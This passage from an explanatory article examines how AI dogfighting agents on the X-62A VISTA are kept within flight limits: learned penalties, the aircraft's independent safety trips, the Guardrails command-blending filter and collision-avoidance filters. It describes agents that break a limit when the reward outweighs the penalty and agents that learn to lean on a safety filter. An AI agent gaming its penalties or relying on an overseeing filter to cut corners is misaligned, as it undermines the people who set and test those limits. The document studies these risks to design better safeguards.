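Rules also came from pilots who flew with the agents. In one case Graham describes, pilots on early test flights found Shield AI's agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance from the target. The engineers built it into the training, and Graham reports immediate improvements in precision and safety on later flights.

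Shield AI has not published the rule, but the physics suggests its general form. Imagine a jet chasing another from directly behind, with a limit of 1,000 feet. If the chasing jet can slow down at a rate a, the highest closure c from which it can still stop closing in time is

c = √(2a(R − 1,000))

where R is the distance between the jets in feet. Suppose a is 16 feet per second every second, or about half a g. At 4,000 feet the chaser can safely close at about 210 miles per hour, and at 2,000 feet at about 120. At 1,250 feet it can close at only 60. An agent that holds a closure of 120 miles per hour all the way from 4,000 feet looks cautious at first, yet it will break the limit unless it turns away.

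Human pilots make the same mistake, as in the 2013 collision off Maryland. A pilot who closes too fast also has little time to aim before breaking off, which may be why the new rule improved the agent's shooting as well as its safety.

Graham does not say that the agent had broken any limit. A minimum separation only sets how close the agent may get, so an agent can respect it and still approach in a way that leaves its pilots no time to step in. The closure rule covers the whole approach. Shield AI has not published the agent's reward, so the cause of the aggressive flying is unknown, but a reward that favors being closer would encourage it.

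There is little evidence for the improvement. Graham doesn't give the number of flights or the closure rates before and after the change, and he works for the company that made the change. His account is useful mainly because it describes a fault that simulation had missed. He says one of the main lessons of the live tests was that the simulator and the real aircraft do not match exactly.

### Why a learned limit is weaker than an enforced one

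An agent trained with a penalty for breaking a flight limit will still learn to break it if the expected gain is larger than the penalty. Suppose a kill earns 100 points and dropping below the altitude floor loses 10. If diving through the floor raises the chance of a kill from 50 to 65 percent, the dive adds 15 points on average, which is more than the penalty, so training will reinforce it. Raising the penalty to 20 points would fix this case, but the engineers would still have to guess the greatest advantage the agent could ever gain by breaking the rule. If they made the penalty enormous, the agent might learn to stay far above the floor or to avoid the fight.

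Graham says that before its agents were ready for live flight in ACE, Shield AI expected them to win more than 90 percent of the fights they started on the offensive and lose fewer than 10 percent of those they started on the defensive. Near-zero safety violations were also a top priority, but an agent learns all of these goals through the same weights.

An agent can break a limit it has learned well if the simulator doesn't match the aircraft. Suppose it has learned to pull out of a vertical dive at 600 miles per hour at the last safe moment for a 5 g pull-out. If the real jet delivers only 4.5 g, the pull-out takes about 6,000 feet instead of 5,400, and the agent ends up several hundred feet too low despite following its training exactly.

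It is also hard to know whether an agent has learned a limit. Engineers can count violations in simulation and then in flight, roughly as Colonel Valpiani describes in *The AI Test Force*, an Airman Magazine article, but a count of zero shows only that the agent stayed within the limit in the situations they tested. Valpiani also says people can ask a machine-learning program to do the same thing twice and potentially get "two completely different outcomes".

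In 2025, an agent flying the X-62A in a missile-evasion test made a maneuver that nobody had expected. It needed to go left. A pilot would have banked left and pulled, but the agent banked right and pushed, and its crew floated out of their seats under negative g. Lieutenant James Wang, who was on board, called the flight "extremely nauseating". According to Aerospace America, the crews on these flights took back the controls whenever an agent exceeded the safety parameters. The magazine does not say that this maneuver broke a limit, and it may not have, because engineers can only penalize behavior they have thought of.

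A limit outside the agent avoids most of these problems. A monitor that compares the altitude with a fixed number works the same way however strange the agent's command is, and engineers can read its code. Test pilots can also try to defeat it, as they did in September 2024 with a filter on the X-62A, according to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026). Hobbs and colleagues wanted the outside layer to be completely independent, so that it could handle safety while the network handled the mission.

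The War Zone describes the X-62A's safety trips as part of the AI agents, but The Air Current describes them as a separate system that dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. The Air Current's account is more reliable because it draws on an interview with Bill Gray, a safety pilot in ACE. Gray said the team left the trips unchanged because it was handing the jet to "completely unproven robots". He also said every test was rated low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. That rating is lower than the Test Center's scale would suggest for fights against a human pilot, and Gray attributed it to the trips rather than to anything the agents had learned.

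An outside limit works only if its data is accurate. Search notes that the ACE agents got the opponent's position from the other aircraft instead of from sensors. If the monitor used the same data, a fault in it could have misled both the agent and the monitor. A limit that triggers too often also ruins the test. Training therefore still matters, because an agent that has learned the limits well will rarely reach them.

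The record of no training-rule violations is hard to interpret. The rules normally let fighters come within 500 feet of each other, and the closest pass that officials have reported for September 2023 was 2,000 feet. Officials have also not said how often the trips disconnected an agent before it could break a rule, so nobody outside the program can tell how much of the record came from the agents and how much from the system around them.

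## Automatic trips that disconnect the agent

Each of the agent's commands passes through several layers of software before anything on the X-62A moves. A safety trip acts near the end of this path, close to the control surfaces, so it can stop the agent whatever the agent is trying to do. Public descriptions name the layers but don't fully show how they connect, so the order given here is partly an inference.

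### From the agent to the control surfaces

The agent runs on a computer inside the jet. Agents flew the X-62A for more than 17 hours in December 2022, according to *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power*, a Lockheed Martin press release on ASDNews. They probably ran on the mission computer nicknamed the "Einstein Box", which the release describes as the core of Lockheed Martin's System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS).

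SACS connects the agent to the rest of the aircraft. In the flights described in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, it passed measurements of the jet's motion to the experimental software and converted load-factor commands into the pitch-rate commands that the lower layers accept. The Air Force ordered it to test autonomy for Skyborg, an AFRL program for uncrewed aircraft, rather than for dogfights (Edwards Air Force Base, *X62A Vista*).

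The next layer, Lockheed Martin's Model Following Algorithm, works out the surface movements that make the X-62A imitate the simulated aircraft. For pitch, a simple scheme of this kind is

change in tail angle = (wanted pitch acceleration − present pitch acceleration) / (pitch acceleration per degree of tail)

Suppose the simulated F-16 would pitch up with an acceleration of 20 degrees per second squared, while the X-62A is accelerating at only 5. If each degree of tail movement adds 10, the tail has to move another 1.5 degrees. The computer repeats this calculation many times a second.

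VISTA's first test project, in September 1995, used a cruder method. Kivioja, Larson and colleagues (1996), in *A Limited Evaluation of Predicting Pilot Opinion of Aircraft Handling Qualities*, describe a system that fed measurements such as pitch rate and angle of attack (the angle at which air meets the jet) back into the controls. Engineers adjusted the strength of each signal until the jet behaved roughly as they wanted. After the flights, they found that all ten simulated aircraft had less damping than they had asked for, so the nose took more swings to settle. Thurling and Landers (2001), in *VISTA*, a briefing for software researchers, recommended model following because it could simulate an aircraft over its full envelope. Dogfights require this because speed and load change from second to second.

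Calspan's VISTA Simulation System (VSS) then commands the tail, the rudder, the flaperons (wing surfaces that act as both flaps and ailerons) and the engine. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that when the Air Force used the jet to imitate the F-22 in the 1990s, one of two simulation computers ran the F-22's control laws and drove the jet's own digital flight controls.

The F-16's original flight control computer is the last computer in the chain. Calspan (2022) stresses that the VSS runs alongside this computer and does not replace it, so the crew still has a working F-16 if the VSS disconnects.

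| Layer | Supplier | What it does | State in December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | ACE and AFRL teams | Chooses the maneuver | Changed almost daily during the campaign |
| SACS | Lockheed Martin | Links the agent to the simulation | New |
| Model Following Algorithm | Lockheed Martin | Makes the jet respond like the simulated aircraft | New |
| VSS | Calspan | Commands the surfaces and engine | New version, first flown on 20 September 2022 |
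| Flight control computer | Part of the F-16 | Moves the surfaces, and flies the jet when the VSS is off | Original |
| Safety trips | Part of VISTA since the 1990s | Disconnect the VSS | Unchanged, according to The Air Current |

Most of the systems between the agent and the control surfaces were therefore only months old. In October 2022 Calspan still planned to finish integrating SACS in November, and the first ACE test window opened on 1 December.

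### Where the monitor sits

In Thurling and Landers's diagram, the pilot's disengage switch and a set of automatic monitors can each cut off the simulation computers before their commands reach the actuators that move the control surfaces. Calspan's 2005 brochure *VISTA In-Flight Simulator* calls the automatic part the VISTA Integrity Monitor. It has four copies for redundancy and backs up the safety pilot when the simulation system or the airplane nears a limit.

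The agent has no obvious way to change this monitor. It sends commands to a simulated aircraft, while the monitor compares measurements of the real aircraft with fixed limits, so the agent can affect the monitor only through the way the jet flies. This is an inference from the system's layout, because no public document describes the barriers between the agent's computer and the monitor.

Redundancy also helps to explain why the system hands over to the F-16's own controls. The 2001 equipment diagram shows that the simulation system has two sets of rate gyros, which measure how fast the jet is rotating, and the F-16 has four. With two sensors, a computer can detect that they disagree but not which one is wrong, while with four it can outvote a faulty one. When the simulation system's sensors disagree, the safe choice is to disconnect that system and rely on the F-16's sensors.

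Engineers most likely replaced the simulation computers during the upgrade but kept the monitor and its limits. This would explain why The Air Current reports that the trips stayed the same, even though Edwards Air Force Base announced that the upgrade would "fully replace" the VSS, and Hobbs and colleagues treat the trips as part of the VSS. It also fits Calspan's remark that AI testing relied on the jet's "unmodified aircraft safety systems".

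The crew may have had some control over the limits. In 2001 they could open a page called "safety trips" on a cockpit display, but Thurling and Landers do not say whether the crew could change anything there.

### What happens in a trip

In 2001, the load-factor limits with the simulation system engaged were 6.8 g upward and 2.44 g downward, compared with 9 g upward for an ordinary F-16. If those limits still applied, an agent chasing another jet and pulling harder to bring its nose onto the target would trigger the monitor as the load approached 6.8 g.

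An automatic trip would first disconnect the simulation system, so the agent's commands no longer reached the control surfaces. The jet would then steady itself under the F-16's normal controls, and the safety pilot would take over.

The gap between 6.8 g and 9 g gives this sequence time to work. A load rising at 5 g per second would cross that gap in 0.44 seconds, and a pilot would struggle to notice the problem and react in that time.

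Bill Gray told The Air Current that a trip can be "disconcerting" because "things still look like they're going bad initially, but then they slowly get better". A trip changes which computer commands the control surfaces, but it cannot instantly change the jet's path. An aircraft that trips in a 45-degree dive at 600 miles per hour loses about 620 feet in the next second. If the agent was pulling out of the dive when it exceeded the load limit, steadying the jet may reduce the pull that was leveling it. The jet therefore loses altitude during a trip that protects its structure, which is one reason to fight well above the ground.

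Some automatic monitors briefly take control and then return it to the program they supervise. Hobbs and colleagues call a monitor "latched" if it holds control until certain conditions are met. The X-62A's trips are closer to the latched kind, because they end with a person flying. In the Have Leash plan, someone on board had to switch the neural network on again for each test point.

### What the limits cover

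The jet already had more than 100 automatic trips in 1995, the year Calspan began operating it for the Air Force, according to Kivioja and colleagues. The Air Current reports that the trip system was proven in the late 1990s, but the magazine may be describing a later, larger version, since the number of trips had passed 200 by the time of the AI flights. The Air Force now credits the jet with 30 years of onboard safety protections, Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program*, and that figure also points to the mid-1990s.

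The trips in 1995 guarded against excessive loads, failures of sensors or computers, and commands that shook the structure. Hobbs and colleagues give examples of what such a system may watch:

- the position of each control surface and how fast it is moving
- angle of attack and sideslip (how far the nose points to one side of the direction of flight)
- load factor, both vertical and sideways
- airspeed
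- roll angle, roll rate and yaw angle

Monitoring the control surfaces gives earlier warning than monitoring only the jet's motion, because a tail can swing back and forth too quickly before the aircraft has had time to respond. A single bad command may be harmless by itself but part of a growing oscillation. Bowers and Thomas found that the XQ-58A's protections could miss such oscillations.

Hobbs and colleagues offer the list only as examples, but everything on it concerns the X-62A's own motion, not its distance to another aircraft. They also state that the trip system monitors only variables of this type and is separate from the functions that prevent collisions and keep the jet inside the range.

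The War Zone, by contrast, says the safety trips include code that helps the jet avoid midair and ground collisions. Both descriptions could be accurate if the ACE team added collision checks to the agents' software without changing the older trips. That would also explain why The War Zone and The Air Current disagree about whether the trips are part of the agents or the aircraft.

In 2015 a Test Pilot School project called Have Raider tested a program that flew the X-62A, also known as VISTA, into formation with a lead aircraft without an automatic trip for collisions. The jet had a system for avoiding midair collisions, but it only recorded when it would have acted, and the safety pilot was the main protection.

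The trips are good evidence for Gray's statement that every test was low risk, as far as it concerns what an agent might do to its own aircraft, such as pulling too hard or losing control. They are weaker evidence that flying head-on at another F-16 was low risk, because the published descriptions of the original system don't indicate that it would have noticed the other jet. Protection against a midair collision must have come largely from the separation rules, the crews of both aircraft and any checks the team added.

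Kohler writes that the current upgrade will add radar and other sensors and let the X-62A work with other airborne agents in more complex tests. Limits that describe only one jet may leave out more of the hazards in those tests, because more aircraft will be involved.

### Flying a changed agent within hours

When engineers change software that an aircraft's safety depends on, they normally need a long time to verify the new version before anyone flies it. VISTA's designers avoided most of this work by designing the aircraft so that its safety did not depend on the simulation software. According to Calspan's brochure, the simulation system is not "safety-of-flight critical", so engineers can change it quickly without extensive verification. Thurling and Landers told researchers that a change could be ready to fly in less than an hour.

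The Air Force used almost the opposite wording in 2024, when it announced that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of "flight-critical" software. The two descriptions are compatible if "flight-critical" means the software was flying the aircraft. An error in it could put the jet into a bad maneuver, but the monitor, the F-16's own controls and the safety pilot did not depend on the software being correct.

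The team changed an average of nearly 4,800 lines per flight, if the total covers only the 21 flights. The announcement does not separate changes to the agents from changes to the software that connected them to the jet. The total measures how much code the team was able to change, not how much the agents improved.

The clearest evidence that the trips allowed this pace comes from AACO, AFRL's beyond-visual-range program, which shared the aircraft in December 2022. According to AFRL, an AACO official said the design of the trip system was key to speeding up the tests. The team could fly an agent, update it using the flight data and fly the new version within hours, without airworthiness or safety problems. This is the program's own assessment, but it matches what the aircraft's operators had been promising since 2001.

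The arrangement is much older than machine learning in fighters. In 1996 VISTA tested a "self-designing" controller that estimated the aircraft's characteristics in flight and adjusted itself to them. Thurling and Landers report that the aircraft handled well enough to land with a simulated loss of one of its two horizontal tails. Like a learned agent, the controller could behave in ways its engineers had not specified in advance.

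Weingarten (2004), in *Flight and Aerospace Research*, counts 334 VISTA flights from 1999 to 2001, many of them to train test pilots. A student flying a deliberately bad simulated aircraft gives a monitor many chances to trip, though Weingarten does not record how often the trips acted.

Engineers still had reason to check new software on the ground, because a program that crashes or sends its commands in the wrong format wastes a flight even if it doesn't endanger the aircraft. During the same contract, VISTA's operators built a test station where they could run the flight software before loading it onto the jet. One of the station's computers imitated the simulation computer, and another imitated the F-16's avionics.

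The trips made it acceptable to fly a new agent without proving it safe, but pilots could not use them to predict how it would behave. An agent that approached gently one day might close much faster the next, after overnight retraining. The team had to decide separately whether a changed agent should repeat the easier tests first.

### When a trip is unnecessary

A trip ends the test point. Once the safety pilot has control, the crews have to separate, climb and return to their starting positions before they can try again. Preventing a dangerous maneuver is well worth the interruption. But a trip can also stop a harmless maneuver near a limit, and then the team loses data without avoiding any danger. Engineers call this kind of false alarm a nuisance trip.

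In the 1995 project, Kivioja and colleagues planned to test 18 simulated aircraft, each with different handling. They dropped six because the simulation either tripped off in flight or poorly matched the intended aircraft. They do not say how many failed for each reason, so trips may have removed up to a third of the planned set. These were landing tests, which involved gentler flying than a dogfight.

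Having many limits makes nuisance trips more likely. Suppose that on any given test point each of 200 limits has a one-in-a-thousand chance of tripping without good reason. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one nuisance trip is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

or about one test point in five or six. The real chances are not independent, since a hard turn pushes several measurements toward their limits at once, and this lowers the total. They are also unlikely to be equal, because a dogfight spends much of its time near the limits on load factor and angle of attack and little near some of the others.

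Loosening the limits would cause fewer trips, but it would also leave less time for recovery. With the load rising at 5 g per second, a limit of 6.8 g leaves 0.44 seconds before the jet reaches 9 g, and a limit of 8 g leaves 0.2 seconds. If the monitor and the controls together take a quarter of a second to stop the rise, only the 6.8 g limit protects the jet. But 7 g is a normal load for a fighter in a hard turn, and an agent that pulled 7 g would trip that limit every time.

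Engineers can also reduce false alarms by having the monitor wait until several readings in a row are over the limit, so that one bad measurement does not end a test. At 100 readings per second, waiting for three takes 0.03 seconds, during which a load rising at 5 g per second grows by 0.15 g. The delay is worth accepting to filter out electrical noise, but it does not help an agent that really is flying close to the limit.

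Hobbs and colleagues suggest also using the trip limits in training, by ending each simulated run when the aircraft would have tripped, so that the agent learns to stay inside them. For this to work, the simulated limits have to match the real ones. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* describes a similar rule for a simulated X-62A, in which a run ended if the aircraft exceeded limits on speed, load factor or angle of attack. The researchers tuned a collision-avoidance filter until its evasive maneuvers stayed within those limits. Without that tuning, the filter could have caused a trip while the aircraft was avoiding a collision.

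An experiment can set tighter limits than the system's. A cockpit display in Thurling and Landers's briefing shows a simulated aircraft limited to between +6 and −2 g, within the system's limits of +6.8 and −2.44 g. If the simulated aircraft stays within its limits, it should stop pulling before the monitor acts, with a margin of 0.8 g on the upper side. The X-62A could give an agent a similar margin by simulating an F-16 with a lower load limit than a real one.

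Nobody has published how large a buffer the ACE team left. Hobbs and colleagues listed buffer size as an open question for Have Leash in 2022, and wanted designers to decide in advance how many missed dangers and false alarms they would accept. Choosing a buffer is harder for a dogfight than for formation flying, because a fighter that stays well clear of its limits gives up some of the performance it needs to win. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* criticizes conservative trips for this reason and proposes blending the agent's commands with safe ones as the aircraft nears a limit.

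## Correcting the agent's commands instead of disconnecting it

A trip ends the test point even if the agent was only slightly over a limit. Another approach is to leave the agent connected and change its command just enough to keep the aircraft safe. Both are forms of run-time assurance, in which a program simple enough for engineers to check monitors one that is too complicated to check, and overrides it when safety requires. The F-16's ground-collision system falls between the two, because it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up, then gives control back. Hobbs and colleagues planned a command-correcting filter for Have Leash.

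In September 2024, a year after the dogfights, the Test Pilot School flew a system called Guardrails on the X-62A. It mixes the pilot's command with a safe command, giving the safe command more weight as the aircraft approaches a limit. Andrew Singletary and three university colleagues describe the method and the flights in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. Singletary runs 3Laws, which is turning this research into products, so he has an interest in the result.

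### Predicting whether the aircraft can still recover

The method starts with a safety function, h, which the computer calculates from the aircraft's position and motion. It is positive while the aircraft is inside a limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For an altitude floor it is

h = H − H_min

where H is the jet's altitude and H_min is the floor. For a geofence, an invisible wall around the permitted airspace, the team converted the distance to the wall into a time to reach it. When several limits apply at once, the computer uses the smallest h. Engineers therefore have to put the limits on a common scale first, since 300 feet and five seconds cannot be compared directly.

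The value of h alone can be misleading. A jet 1,500 feet above the floor has the same h whether it is flying level or diving, but the diving jet may already be unable to level off before reaching the floor. Guardrails therefore predicts what would happen if the jet immediately stopped following the pilot's commands and flew a backup maneuver. The backup is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, to the left or right, whichever is shorter. Turning around keeps the jet inside the geofence, and staying level keeps it between the floor and the ceiling.

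The computer predicts the jet's path through this maneuver for a fixed number of seconds, T, and finds the smallest margin along the way:

h_I = min( smallest h on the predicted path, h_b at time T )

The second term, h_b, checks that the jet has finished the turn by the end of the prediction. If h_I is zero or more, the jet can turn around without breaking any limit and will end up flying away from the fence. The predicted safe set is every aircraft state for which this is true. The computer only has to check whether the jet is inside the set now, so nobody has to draw its boundary in advance.

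Suppose a jet is flying at 800 feet per second, 1,500 feet above the floor. In level flight, the backup maneuver loses no height, so h_I is 1,500 feet. In a 30-degree dive, the jet would lose about 1,290 feet leveling off at 3 g, according to the dive formula used for a hard altitude floor, so h_I is about 210 feet. The real backup maneuver would lose more height because it banks the jet while leveling it, which directs part of the wing's lift sideways.

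### Mixing the two commands

The command that Guardrails sends to the aircraft is

u = (1 − λ) · u_desired + λ · u_backup

λ = e^(−β · max(0, h_I))

Here u_desired is the pilot's command, u_backup is the command that would fly the backup maneuver, and λ is the share of control that goes to the backup. The constant β sets how close to a limit the jet gets before the backup has much influence.

Singletary and his colleagues do not give the β they used. If it were 0.002 per foot, the level jet in the example would have λ = e^(−3), or about 0.05, and the pilot would have 95 percent of the control. The diving jet would have λ = e^(−0.42), or about 0.66. If its pilot pushed the stick forward to command 0.5 g while the backup commanded 3 g, the aircraft would receive 0.34 × 0.5 + 0.66 × 3, or about 2.15 g, and the nose would come up even though the pilot was pushing it down.

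When h_I reaches zero, at the edge of the predicted safe set, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. The backup maneuver is the only action known to be safe there, and the jet flies exactly that maneuver, which makes it possible to prove mathematically that the jet cannot leave the set. Further inside, the pilot's command can also influence the jet.

Most filters of this type look for the safe command closest to the pilot's. With a backup maneuver, that means calculating how the whole predicted path would shift if the jet's current state were slightly different, and the calculation grows quickly with the number of variables. Guardrails skips this step, which keeps the calculation manageable for its simplified eight-variable aircraft model. The drawback is that λ depends only on the jet's state, not on the pilot's command. A pilot close to the floor who is already correcting properly still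 gets a mixture, at least until the jet has moved away from the limit.

### How much room the turn needs

For a level turn at speed V and bank angle φ, the radius and load factor are

R = V² / (g · tan φ)

n = 1 / cos φ

The jet reached a 75-degree bank in one of the tests. Its speed is not public, but at 800 feet per second, a level turn at this bank has a radius of about 5,300 feet and a load of 3.9 g. The test limit was 4 g, which a level turn reaches at about 75.5 degrees, so the backup could not have turned much harder.

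A jet flying straight at a fence has to turn through 90 degrees before it stops getting closer. At these values the turn takes about 10 seconds and brings the jet one turn radius closer to the fence, so it must begin a mile before the fence, plus another 800 feet for every second the jet spends rolling into the bank. At 60 degrees of bank the load is only 2 g, but the radius grows to about 11,500 feet.

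The team had previously tried Guardrails on small four-rotor drones, and one stopped from more than 62 miles per hour without crossing a virtual fence. The drone's backup maneuver was to stop. A fighter cannot stop in midair, so a fence affects its flying from much farther away.

### Fourteen attempts to break the limits

The tests took place at Edwards between 9 and 20 September 2024 and covered 14 test points in five flights. Pilots had instructions to fly at the limits and try to break them.

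| Limits in force | What the pilot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor, 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick, asking for far more than 4 g | Load exceeded the limit by fractions of a g |
| Floor at 18,700 ft, ceiling at 22,700 ft | Started just under 21,000 ft, pushed against the ceiling, then against the floor | Both limits held, but the jet bobbed up and down near the floor |
| Geofence | Flew straight at the fence, then tried for about 25 seconds to roll toward it | The jet banked and flew parallel to the fence |
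| Geofence and floor | Descended toward both at about five degrees nose-down | The jet banked to about 60 degrees and pulled 1 to 3 g; both limits held |
| Geofence, floor and load factor | Attacked the limits repeatedly, in one test for 10 minutes | Geofence and floor held; load overshot slightly |

The load factor overshot because Guardrails enforced that limit differently. It restricted requests to between 0.2 g and 4 g instead of mixing commands. This would be enough if the jet approached the commanded load smoothly and never went past it, as the team's model assumed, but the real aircraft's response was more complicated. Singletary and his colleagues suggest either cutting off commands a little below the real limit or using a better model.

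The bobbing came from the mixing itself. As the jet approached the floor, λ rose and the backup pushed the nose up. The margin then grew, λ fell, and the pilot's downward command dominated again. A larger λ near the limit would have damped the motion by giving the pilot less control. The team decided against this because it gave pilot authority there a high priority. λ stayed below 1 throughout the altitude test, so the pilot always had some control, but in the geofence test it was close to 1 while the pilot was trying to roll toward the fence.

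Guardrails also began to intervene earlier than necessary at the floor. This is a milder form of nuisance trip because the test continues, though the pilot loses some control in airspace that is still safe.

The test of the geofence and floor together ended when the pilot took over after about 140 seconds. The published account gives no reason for the takeover. It counts the test point as a success and reports a 100 percent success rate overall.

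Fourteen successes alone are weak evidence, since a system that failed on 19 percent of attempts would still pass 14 in a row about one time in twenty. The tests are stronger evidence than that calculation implies because the pilots were trying to make the system fail. They also had plenty of room below them if it did. If the team measured the 18,700-foot floor from sea level, it was more than three miles above the Edwards airfield. Because the floor existed only in software, the team could put it wherever a failure would be harmless. The XQ-58A team couldn't do this with the bounds built into its aircraft.

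### A human pilot and an empty sky

A human, rather than an AI agent, flew the X-62A on every Guardrails test point. Singletary and his colleagues present Guardrails as a system for supervising AI agents too, and the mathematics doesn't require the desired command to come from a person. But a test pilot told to push against a limit knows the software will resist, while an agent that learned to fly in a simulator without the filter has never had a jet depart from its commands. It might respond with stronger commands, which could make the bobbing near the floor worse. Nobody has published a flight test that would settle whether this happens.

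The proof also requires the desired command to change smoothly as the state of the aircraft changes. Many neural networks meet this condition, at least in theory. An agent that chooses from a list of maneuvers would not, because a tiny change in the opponent's position could switch it from a left turn to a right turn.

Other assumptions fit a dogfight less well. The backup maneuver assumes that the jet is banked less than 90 degrees, but fighters often roll past that to pull down toward an opponent. The equations that describe the jet's attitude break down when the nose points straight up or down. They also treat the jet as a single point flying exactly where its nose points, and they leave out wind. A wind of 100 feet per second toward the fence would carry the jet about 1,000 feet closer during the 10 seconds it needs to turn parallel. Guardrails keeps measuring the jet's real position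 and would detect the drift, but each new prediction would still place the jet too far from the fence.

The model also leaves out changes in speed, and the jet lost speed rapidly in some of the tests. If its wing can pull at most 6 g at 800 feet per second, it can pull only about 3.4 g at 600, which is not enough for a level turn at 75 degrees of bank. The jet would have to reduce its bank or descend, so it would no longer be flying the backup maneuver used in the proof. The team proposes limiting pitch and angle of attack to address this.

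The largest gap for a dogfight is that there was no other aircraft to avoid. Singletary and his colleagues leave this for future work, in which h would include the distance to the other jet and an evasive maneuver would replace the level turn. A fence doesn't move, so the computer only has to predict the motion of one aircraft, but with an opponent it also has to assume what the other pilot will do.

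In a level 4 g turn, a jet accelerates sideways at about 125 feet per second squared and needs about four seconds to move 1,000 feet off its original path. Two jets closing at 1,200 miles per hour cover about 7,000 feet in that time. If the opponent turns equally hard toward the same side, the sideways movements cancel out and the jets gain no separation. Evasion can be guaranteed to work only under some assumption about the opponent, such as an agreement that each pilot keeps to the right.

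### Collision avoidance with a neural network at the controls

The closest published work on these two gaps is a simulation study, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*. Tamas Molnar, who also worked on Guardrails, led it, and Kerianne Hobbs, of the Have Leash analysis, was a co-author. The study's filter is the same type as the one in that plan and searches for the safe command closest to the desired one.

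For a second aircraft, the safety function is

h = distance between the aircraft − ρ

where ρ is a radius that covers the size of both aircraft and any extra buffer. The filter then requires that

rate of change of h ≥ −γ · h

This limits how fast the margin may shrink. The basic simulations used γ = 0.1 per second, which lets the margin shrink by at most a tenth of its current size each second. If 1,000 feet remain, the aircraft may close at up to 100 feet per second, or 68 miles per hour. Pilots suggested the same idea to Shield AI as a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance, but here software enforces it in flight.

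In the basic scenario, the other aircraft starts 10,000 feet to the right and flies a straight line that would cause a collision in 25 seconds. The filter prevents the collision, but the scenario is easy because the gap closes at only 400 feet per second and the separation distance ρ is 30 meters (about 100 feet), a tenth of the separation Shield AI has published for the X-62A.

The same settings would be unusable in a head-on pass. At a closure rate of 1,760 feet per second, the rule requires a margin of 17,600 feet, so the filter would have to start changing the agent's commands more than three miles from the opponent, even if the two jets were going to pass each other safely with 2,000 feet between them. Engineers could raise γ, but the evasive maneuver would then have to be more violent.

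Molnar and his colleagues tried three versions of the filter. The first could change the aircraft's speed and pitch but could not make it roll, so it could not turn the aircraft. It avoided the other aircraft by accelerating and climbing, but when the aircraft flew toward a geofence, the filter commanded it to slow down and stop in midair. This counts as safe in the equations because a stopped aircraft doesn't cross the fence. The second version included roll and handled a collision threat and two fences together. The third sent only a direction and speed to the aircraft's existing flight controls, which handled the details. This was simpler to design but led to larger control movements.

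The team then ran the second version on a more realistic model of the X-62A, built from flight-test data. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning flew the simulated jet toward another aircraft, and the filter altered its commands to produce an evasive maneuver. This shows that such a filter can work with a learned controller. But the network had been trained only to hold a set altitude, heading and speed, not to keep steering back toward the other aircraft as a dogfighting agent would.

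The researchers kept the filter within the limits of the jet's controls only by tuning it, so they had no formal guarantee that it would stay within them. They named the backup-maneuver method, the basis of Guardrails, as a way to close this gap, and left tests on a real aircraft for later. The 2024 flights closed the gap for roll rate and load factor, apart from the small overshoots.

### "Enhanced safety rules" in 2026

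The Air Force tested something similar in April 2026, in a project called HAVE HOLIDAYS. According to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the project put several new technologies on the X-62A's mission computer at once. They included an autonomous agent from outside the main contractors and "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous vehicles from violating "user-established operational limits". All the ground testing for this project and the infrared-sensor intercepts that ran alongside it took less than three months.

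Little else is public. Kohler does not say how the rules work, what the limits were, or whether the aircraft ever reached one. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* describes the rules as constraints on AI systems but adds no technical detail. They might blend commands as Guardrails does, cap them at a fixed value, or switch the agent off. Neither account links the rules to Singletary's work.

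The phrase "user-established" suggests that the team can change the limits from one test to the next. If the outside agent flew with the rules active, that would be a significant step beyond the 2024 flights, because software would have corrected an agent instead of a human. Kohler lists the agent and the rules as separate parts of the project and does not say whether they ran together. He also describes the project as preparation for later flights, to reduce the technical risk of integrating new systems, so it may have been a check that the software worked on the jet rather than a hard test of the limits.

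### Choosing between a trip and a correction

The clearest advantage of correcting commands is that the test continues. In the 10-minute Guardrails test, the pilot repeatedly tried to exceed the limits, and nobody had to reset the aircraft. If the system had tripped instead, each attempt would have ended the test point. For a learned agent that spends much of a fight near its limits, corrections could allow many more test points per flight.

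A trip is easier to check, though, because its code is simple. Proving that the aircraft will recover afterward is harder, so engineers rely on a wide margin, the F-16's normal controls and the safety pilot. The proof behind Guardrails covers the recovery, but only for a simplified model of the aircraft. The load-factor tests had small, harmless overshoots because the real jet behaved differently from that model.

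Correction and disconnection can be used together, with correction handling ordinary approaches to a limit and the trips acting as a backup if it fails. Guardrails issued its commands upstream of the VISTA Simulation System, which the trips can disconnect, so a fault in the new software would still have left the trips in place. The Guardrails load limit was intended partly to avoid causing trips. If the 2001 trip limit of 6.8 g still applied, a jet that slightly overshot 4 g would have been well below it.

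Correcting the agent's commands makes it harder to tell how much of the flying in a dogfight test is the agent's. With trips, the agent chooses every maneuver until the trip and none after it. With a correction, the aircraft flies a mixture of the agent's commands and the backup maneuver. If λ is 0.66 as an agent dives after an opponent, most of the pull-out comes from the backup maneuver, and a recovery that looks skillful may have little to do with the agent. An opponent who knows where the floor is could also drag the fight down to it, leaving the agent with only part of its control.

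Hobbs and colleagues list training with the filter running as one way to keep a network from commanding something dangerous. This makes the agent better at working with the filter but gives it less reason to learn the limits itself. An agent that can dive at the floor and let the backup level the jet may learn to do so whenever it helps. Its safety record would then depend on the filter, even in fights where the filter hardly seemed to act.

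To separate the two, engineers would have to record λ and both commands throughout each fight. They could then judge the agent on the parts where λ was close to zero. But this would leave out the moments nearest the floor and the other jet, when a pilot most needs to know what the agent would have done.

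## What the safety pilots did and how much time they had

If an agent did something dangerous that its training and the trips had not prevented, a person on board had to take back control of the jet. The X-62A carried two people, but only one of them needed to be able to fly it.

### Two seats, two jobs

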